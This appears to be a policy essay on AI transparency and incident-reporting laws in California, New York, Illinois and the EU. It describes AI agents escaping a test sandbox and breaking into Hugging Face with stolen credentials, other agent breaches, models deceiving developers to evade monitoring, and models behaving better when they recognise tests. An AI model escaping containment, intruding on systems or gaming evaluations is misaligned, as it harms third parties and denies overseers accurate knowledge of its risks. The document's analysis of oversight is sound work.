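Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place a negligible burden on AI companies. Their main example is the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, which they say would have required each of the few companies it covered to send the government one email every few months. The companies suggested changes to what they would report and how often, but none objected to the basic idea.

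Sending the email is the cheapest part of complying with the rule. Companies also have to produce what it asked for, including the results of safety tests and details of how they protect their model weights. The extra cost is small if a company does this work anyway, and Bommasani and colleagues think most of the relevant information already exists inside companies. But a government that asks only for existing information will learn only what developers have chosen to study. Learning about a risk they have ignored requires new tests, which add to the cost, so the disclosure rules that cost the least are likely to reveal the least.

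Publication can also endanger trade secrets and security, and in the United States it can raise free-speech objections. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but a company's opinion of its own catastrophic risks might not qualify.

Bommasani and colleagues think that companies could reveal much more before such conflicts became serious. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use. The scores don't show why companies disclose so little. Some may have had no reason to publish more, while others may be protecting something valuable.

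Simple reporting rules probably place only a small burden on large companies, but "negligible" is too strong a word for the burden of the whole programme. Winter and Bullock themselves describe audits as less light-touch, and they accept that badly drafted whistleblower laws could help employees leave with trade secrets.

#### Is almost any public spending justified?

Winter and Bullock also think governments should set almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital they devote to keeping their options open. They say that even a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify a measure a thousand times over.

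Whether a measure is worth its cost depends on how much it would improve the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 trillion depends on how well the AI transition goes, and that a measure costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of helping. It breaks even if, when it works, it improves the outcome by 0.002%. To repay its cost a thousand times over, it would have to improve the outcome by 2%, which is a lot to expect from one programme. A measure costing $100 billion, with the same chance of helping, would need that 2% improvement just to break even. The argument supports generous but not unlimited spending.

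Governments could also spend the money in other ways, some of which might reduce the same risks more effectively. Effort and political capital are even scarcer than money, and a legislature that spends months on one AI bill has less time for the next.

The spending argument also depends on the claim about burdens, because with so much at stake, even a very small burden can outweigh the expected benefit. Suppose the measure has a 5% chance of improving the outcome by 0.1%, for an expected benefit of $5 billion. If it also slowed innovation enough to lose 0.005% of the $100 trillion, the loss would cancel that benefit.

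### Other approaches, and what they need to know

Bullock describes private governance, liability and management-based regulation as compatible with his strategy. Permissionless innovation and immediate licensing differ more from it, but all five approaches need some visibility.

**Permissionless innovation** means letting companies develop AI without asking permission first, while the government enforces existing laws and helps industry agree on voluntary standards. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer is a leading supporter. The best argument for it is the record of earlier technologies, especially the internet, which the US government largely left alone in its early years. Winter and Bullock agree that this approach worked better than regulating in advance.

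Bommasani and colleagues take a different lesson from the internet. Its early designers served a small community of people who trusted one another, and the security weaknesses they left proved hard to remove. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count connected machines, compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. This example supports regulation less than it might seem to, because the Defense Department built the early internet and the weaknesses did not come from a lack of government involvement.

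Permissionless innovation needs the least visibility of the five, but it still needs some, because officials cannot enforce export controls or laws against biological weapons if they do not know who has a model that matters. Hadfield and colleagues gave this as one reason for their registry.

**Licensing or precautionary rules**, if adopted now, would stop companies from developing or releasing a powerful model until they had shown it to be safe, much as drug companies must with a new medicine. Their great advantage is that the check comes before any harm. Licensing also generates evidence, because the need for approval gives companies a stronger reason to run safety tests than disclosure rules do.

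It is hard to decide what counts as proof that a model is safe. Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods of testing AI as new and improvised. If no test can show that a model is safe, a strict regulator will approve nothing and a lenient one will approve models on weak evidence. Governments that wait also face this problem, since they would rely on the same tests to notice a danger.

Supporters of stronger controls also want visibility. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered licences for frontier models and called for registration and reporting. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for whistleblower protection. Without these, it warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous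 model before officials knew it existed. Supporters of licensing and supporters of waiting can therefore agree on reporting rules even if they disagree about how long to rely on them alone.

Under **private governance**, the government would certify private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI companies that chose to join. Dean Ball has proposed one version, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed another. Hadfield and Clark also each helped write one of the early proposals for monitoring. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a government and update their rules faster.

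However, companies might choose the most lenient regulator, so a government office would have to check whether each regulator was doing its job. Winter and Bullock note that both proposals include such an office. They add that a private body cannot compel a company that refuses to take part, which would matter most in an emergency.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for certain harms, meaning a company pays even if it was careful, along with punitive damages and compulsory insurance. This gives companies a reason to use what they know to reduce risks, without regulators having to predict which precautions will work.

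Strict liability still requires information. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the AI system caused their injury, and insurers need data to set premiums. Lawsuits can force companies to reveal what they knew, but often too late. US states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, more than three decades after the Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer.

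Weil's proposal fits Bullock's strategy less well than Bullock suggests. Strict liability and compulsory insurance could immediately impose large costs on companies, whereas Bullock's strategy is meant to cost them very little for now.

**Management-based regulation**, which Cary Coglianese has advocated, requires companies to manage their risks but lets them decide how. It suits a technology that developers understand better than regulators do, and companies can change their methods without waiting for a new law. Of the five approaches, it probably depends most on visibility. Under a fixed rule, an inspector can check whether a company has taken a particular precaution, but here the inspector has to understand the company's plan, judge whether it is good enough, and find out whether staff follow it. If nobody does this, a company can comply by writing a weak plan and following it.

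## What must developers disclose today, and who sees it?

California, New York and Illinois all require the largest AI developers to write their own safety frameworks, publish them and follow them. This is a light form of management-based regulation, because no official has to approve the frameworks. The EU gives its regulator much more of the detail. Information can leave a company in four ways: publication by the company, confidential reports to officials, incident notifications to officials, and disclosures by employees.

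California was first, with SB 53. The governor signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Some of its duties begin in January 2027, but those on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later.

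Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers will operate in all three states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

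The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can meet these duties, and developers who don't sign it must show that they comply in some other way.

### Who is covered

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains two tests that the other states copied. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, and the EU has no revenue test.

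Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework or send officials confidential risk reports. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each frontier model they release. But the main civil penalties in all three state laws apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident, and face no fine under those provisions.

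| Law | Who is covered | Published | Reported in confidence | Incident deadline | Models used only inside the company | Audits | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 calculations; most duties also need revenue over $500m | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every 3 months | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In the framework and confidential summaries; no public model report | None | $1m per violation |
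| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Same | None | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Same | Same as New York | Same | Yearly, from 2028 | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic-risk duties presumed above 10^25 | Summary of training data; summaries of framework and model report where needed | Framework and model report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mostly outside the Act | No compliance audit; Code calls for outside testing, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

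The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. New York's original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version cut both by 90%.

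### What the public sees

The state laws require a safety framework to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses its own answers, and none of the laws sets a level of danger or lists the safeguards a company must use. New York requires the description to be "in detail", but California does not. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

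Publishing the framework also makes it binding, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking it. Companies could drop their earlier voluntary promises without legal consequences. A company can still change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could weaken a safeguard before explaining why.

Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must report basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. Companies can meet these requirements with system cards, the documents many of them already publish with new models. There is no waiting period between the report and the release, so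 outside researchers may first see the results on the day the public gets the model.

A company must publish a report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and giving the model to an outside tester does not count. A model used only within the company therefore needs no public report, even if thousands of staff use it.

The EU's Code relies less on publication. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Act separately requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content.

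### What only officials see

In the three states, the main confidential report a large developer must send is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's go to a new office in its financial regulator, and Illinois's go to its emergency management agency.

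These reports could give a government its earliest warning because they cover unreleased models. But they are only summaries, and they normally arrive every three months. If a company finishes an assessment just after one report, the government might not receive a summary of it for almost three months, well past the seven-week break-even point in the earlier example. California also lets the company choose another reasonable schedule as long as it informs the state, while New York's office has to agree to the new schedule.

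Officials can do little with the internal-use summaries. SB 53 allows the state to forward incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but it does not expressly allow the state to forward the summaries. The Illinois law doesn't either. New York's law does let its office pass the summaries to other parts of government. None of the three laws empowers the agency that receives a summary to order safety tests or stop the company from using the model.

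New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and whom officials should contact. A company may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without one. This requirement resembles the national registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, but the statement describes only the company and doesn't tell officials about a model's size or abilities.

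The EU's regulator gets more information and has stronger powers. Companies that follow the Code send their full framework to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, along with a report on each model by about the time of its release. The AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The EU's rules are weaker on internal use, because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market and largely exempts those used only for internal processes that do not affect outsiders' rights. A developer must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a covered model will pass the 10^25 threshold.

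### The federal rule that never took effect

The US government came close to collecting similar information nationally. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for owners of very large computing clusters and for companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 calculations or planned to within six months. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter and then answered its questions about their training plans, the security and ownership of their model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

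The rule would have given officials an earlier view than the state laws do, because developers would have had to report on models that did not exist yet. But the department never issued a final version. The proposal was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025.

The government collected some information from developers under its existing powers, but the permanent quarterly reporting system never started. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel leading developers to report safety test results. The bureau also ran a pilot survey that year. Accounts differ on whether reporting ever began, probably because some describe this early collection and others describe the quarterly system.

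### When something goes wrong

The state laws define a *critical safety incident* in the same way. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

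A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

This high bar leaves out some of the events that matter most to a government waiting to act. For example, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone is hurt. By the time an injury can be traced to the stolen model, a report will do little to help prevent the model's spread. The EU's Code handles this better by asking developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been injured.

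In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

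California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them three. When the deadline starts running may matter just as much. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term the law doesn't define, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. A company might argue that it discovered the incident only when its internal investigation ended. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which leaves less room for delay. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

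The EU's Code sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious damage to health, property or the environment. These deadlines are for a first report, which developers can add to later.

State officials must review companies' incident reports, and they may also review reports from the public. They can forward a report to other parts of government. When they do, they must consider the risks to security and trade secrets, except in New York, where this is optional. The public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests. Instead, each state will publish yearly summaries with the companies' names removed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries may have to be vague, because the laws cover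 so few companies that readers could often guess which one was involved.

### What employees can disclose

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports or never written down. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also protects covered employees who report that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

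If a dismissed employee shows in court that their disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who discovers a dangerous ability while making a model faster would probably not qualify, and neither would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but SB 53 restricts so little that a company could do something very dangerous without breaking any law. An engineer outside the safety team who reported such a danger might have no protection.

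Illinois uses the same narrow definition, and its protection is weaker because the act has no private right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that lead to fines. An employee would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. The Illinois law also exempts employees' reports from public disclosure, but the exemption cites the wrong section of the act.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but an engineer with safety concerns may still be better off in New York. This is because the state's general labour law already covers former employees and individual contractors, and protects reports to a supervisor or public body about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Connecticut has passed a narrower AI law focused on whistleblowers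 and internal reporting of risks, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close most of the gap in California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover employees and contractors whatever their role, and protect them if they reported a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights. The main risk is that more employees could take sensitive material to outsiders, and some would misjudge what was dangerous. The bill limits this risk by protecting disclosures to officials, Congress and people inside the company, so it would not give staff a general right to go to the press.

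### Who checks the disclosures?

All three states prohibit companies from making false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But officials in California and New York have no regular way to check whether a statement is true. They see what companies publish and the summaries companies send them, and companies can redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

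A company that redacts something must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The original New York act would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final act omits that right of access, although the new office can consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

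Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from transparency to verification.

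The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, what it got wrong, and how well its internal controls work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

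The audit has three limits. First, it tests compliance, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass. Second, it covers only the section of the act on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor would not necessarily look for incidents that the company had failed to report. Third, the state has a right to only the redacted report, so officials might never see a serious problem that the auditor found.

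Companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, as they do for financial accounts. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

Two California bills from the 2025–26 session address the supply of trustworthy auditors. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. SB 813 proposed a form of private governance in which the state would approve independent organisations to certify AI developers. The original bill would also have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That would make certification attractive to companies, but it would also make lenient certifiers more dangerous, because their mistakes could cause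 victims to lose compensation.

Outside testers examine the model itself, such as whether it helps with a biological weapon, while compliance auditors check whether the company ran the tests it promised. The EU's Code calls for outside testing in many cases, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified tester. The three states require developers only to describe how they use outsiders and to report how far outsiders took part.

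### How much can a government compel?

**Trade secrets** are the most common reason companies give for withholding information. In the United States, if the government reveals a trade secret, that can count as taking private property, and the government must then compensate the owner. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a federal agency could take property in this way by disclosing data that a company had submitted under a promise of secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients.

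The AI company xAI has made a similar argument against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not said specifically enough which secrets it would lose. This suggests that laws requiring general summaries are fairly safe from such claims. A law that required companies to publish their training methods in full would be easier to challenge.

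**Security** is a better reason to withhold information from the public than to exempt companies from reporting it, since they can send dangerous details to officials in confidence. Confidential reports still create a risk, because a government office that holds information about the weaknesses of every leading model is an obvious target for spies.

**Free speech** is the hardest limit to predict. The First Amendment restricts a state's power to make companies speak, as well as to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient towards rules that require purely factual disclosures about what a business sells. They are much stricter when a rule makes a company express an opinion, especially on a disputed subject.

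California has lost First Amendment cases over disclosure laws in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that businesses assess how their online services might harm children and give the state those assessments on request. The state argued that the assessments would be confidential, but the court did not accept that confidentiality exempted them from the First Amendment. Confidential reports about AI risks may therefore be open to challenge too.

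Climate law offers a closer comparison, because it also concerns predictions of future harm. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked, pending an appeal, a California law requiring large companies to publish their climate-related financial risks, but it let a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions go ahead. The court did not explain the difference in its order, but the emissions law mainly requires measurements, while the financial risk law requires a company's judgement about its future.

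On this reasoning, requirements to disclose a model's release date, its intended uses and the facts of an incident are easy to defend. The summaries of catastrophic risk are the part of SB 53 most open to legal challenge, since experts disagree about how large those risks are. California would have a better argument for requiring them than it had in the social media cases, where the court thought the state was trying to influence which lawful speech people could see online. A rule about bioweapons and cyberattacks is closer to ordinary product safety. SB 53 also lets each company set its own thresholds and describe the risk in its own words.

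A state could reduce the legal risk by asking only for facts, such as which tests a company ran and how the model scored. The state would then need staff who could work out from those facts how dangerous the model was.

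## What has disclosure revealed so far, and what has it missed?

For disclosure to help a government that plans to wait, the information must be true and complete, arrive in time to act on, and let a reader compare companies. Two large studies from late 2025 measured what companies disclosed before California's law took effect, so they provide a baseline but can't show the law's effects. Later work covers the law's first months, and a series of break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 was the first serious test of the new rules.

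### How much do companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators, each describing something a company could make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

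The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates the decline, because the 2025 edition used many new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But most companies in both editions scored lower in 2025. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder indicators may explain part of this, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

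Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

Many of the indicators, such as those on energy use, have little to do with catastrophic risk, but the findings on testing are more relevant. Companies usually publish test results, but they seldom describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its models.

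A more recent comparison, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July, six months after SB 53 took effect. A panel of experts graded nine companies. On information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, two other companies got a B−, and the remaining six got a D+ or lower. No company got above a C+ overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that these grades combine many aspects of a company's conduct and do not certify that any particular model is safe.

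The transparency index's rankings took its team a year to produce, and an ordinary reader could not quickly compare the same documents. The state laws will not make comparison much easier, because each company still chooses its own tests and danger levels.

### What do the safety frameworks promise?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

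AI risk management is young, so low scores against the standards of nuclear power are not surprising. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
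| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. AI companies could borrow these arrangements from other industries without new science, so technical difficulty is a poor reason to leave them out.

For a regulator, the vague wording is a bigger problem than the low scores. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

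SB 53 may make companies' promises even vaguer, because the threat of a fine gives their lawyers a reason to avoid specific commitments. It is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise to pause "as appropriate."

These scores assess companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company may be careful in practice despite having a thin framework, or it may ignore a detailed one.

### Changes that companies do not announce

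Companies also revise their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed.

For 64% of the material changes, the account did not identify both the change and its direction. The share was 30% under a more lenient standard that accepted a vaguer mention of the commitment or its type. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

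The exact figures are uncertain. A language model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no one else coded them independently. Zhu also counted commitments as weakened if they became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the three-quarters figure. Some removed commitments may have been out of date. But even by the lenient standard, nearly a third of the changes went unmentioned.

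SB 53's requirement to explain material changes might not fix this, because a company can give a reason for a revision without listing every commitment it changed.

A marked-up copy showing each deletion and addition would solve most of the problem with almost no effort. Anthropic has published one for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. It has been less open with its Frontier Compliance Framework, whose promise to publish changes closely follows the wording of SB 53. The framework includes a list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them.

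### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI had apparently released it without those safeguards.

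OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with an ability to work autonomously over long periods. But it admitted its wording was "ambiguous", and it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both documents, which is how supporters of disclosure hoped the law would work. But outsiders cannot settle the dispute by reading them, because OpenAI wrote the unclear rule and then explained what it had meant in the same report that announced the release.

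California does not routinely check compliance with SB 53, so *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

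### Who revealed the Hugging Face break-in?

The attack on Hugging Face began with an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept them in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software libraries.

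KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models then found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. About 700 agents took part.

The dates below for the attack and for OpenAI's discovery of its own role come from the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

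| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 10 August | A California official says the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold |
| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their report |
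| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the victim, brought the attack to light. It detected the intrusion, shut it down and published what it knew before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI then chose to reveal its role, and says it also spoke to law enforcement and other authorities.

SB 53 played no part, because legislators had set a high threshold for harm. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists amendments that narrowed some incident categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

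A broader law might have given the state more detail, but it would hardly have warned it earlier. If the deadline had started when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a report would have been due by 23 July under New York's 72-hour rule and by 4 August under California's 15-day rule. Hugging Face had already published its account on 16 July. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so reporting deadlines do little without good monitoring inside the company.

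The signs that OpenAI noticed in May are more troubling, because they came about two months before the attack. If they pointed to the same problem, officials could have learned of it in time had OpenAI been required to report near misses. The public record does not show whether they did. METR and Redwood Research, the organisations that investigated the attack, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore reveals much more about what the agents did than about what the company knew and when. OpenAI could set these terms because it had let the investigators in voluntarily.

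State officials had to use their general powers to find out more. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

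California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

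OpenAI disputes this account. It told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the state is right, subpoenas had not produced a full list of incidents four months after the attack.

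### Other break-ins

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. SB 53 did not cover these breaches either, so the disclosure was voluntary. More than three months may have passed between the first breach and its disclosure, much longer than the seven-week break-even point in the earlier example.

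In another case, autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of OpenAI's connection to the incident only when Reuters reported it, apparently in September. Hugging Face could detect and describe an attack by AI agents because it is an AI company with skilled engineers, but the owner of an ordinary website may never work out what happened.

In July KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had none. By 24 August Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced failures, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would put the most candid ones at the bottom and favor any company that never looked for incidents. The comparison would be fair only if every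 developer had to monitor its agents and report the same kinds of event.

### Why can an honest report mislead?

A company can publish everything it knows and still mislead its readers if its tests give the wrong answer.

**Test recognition** is one way this happens. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and they may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never cheats when it recognises a test and cheats on 10% of all other tasks. If it recognises 80% of tests, the company will measure a cheating rate of 2% and can honestly report it. If the next version behaves the same in real use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.5% and the model will wrongly appear to have improved.

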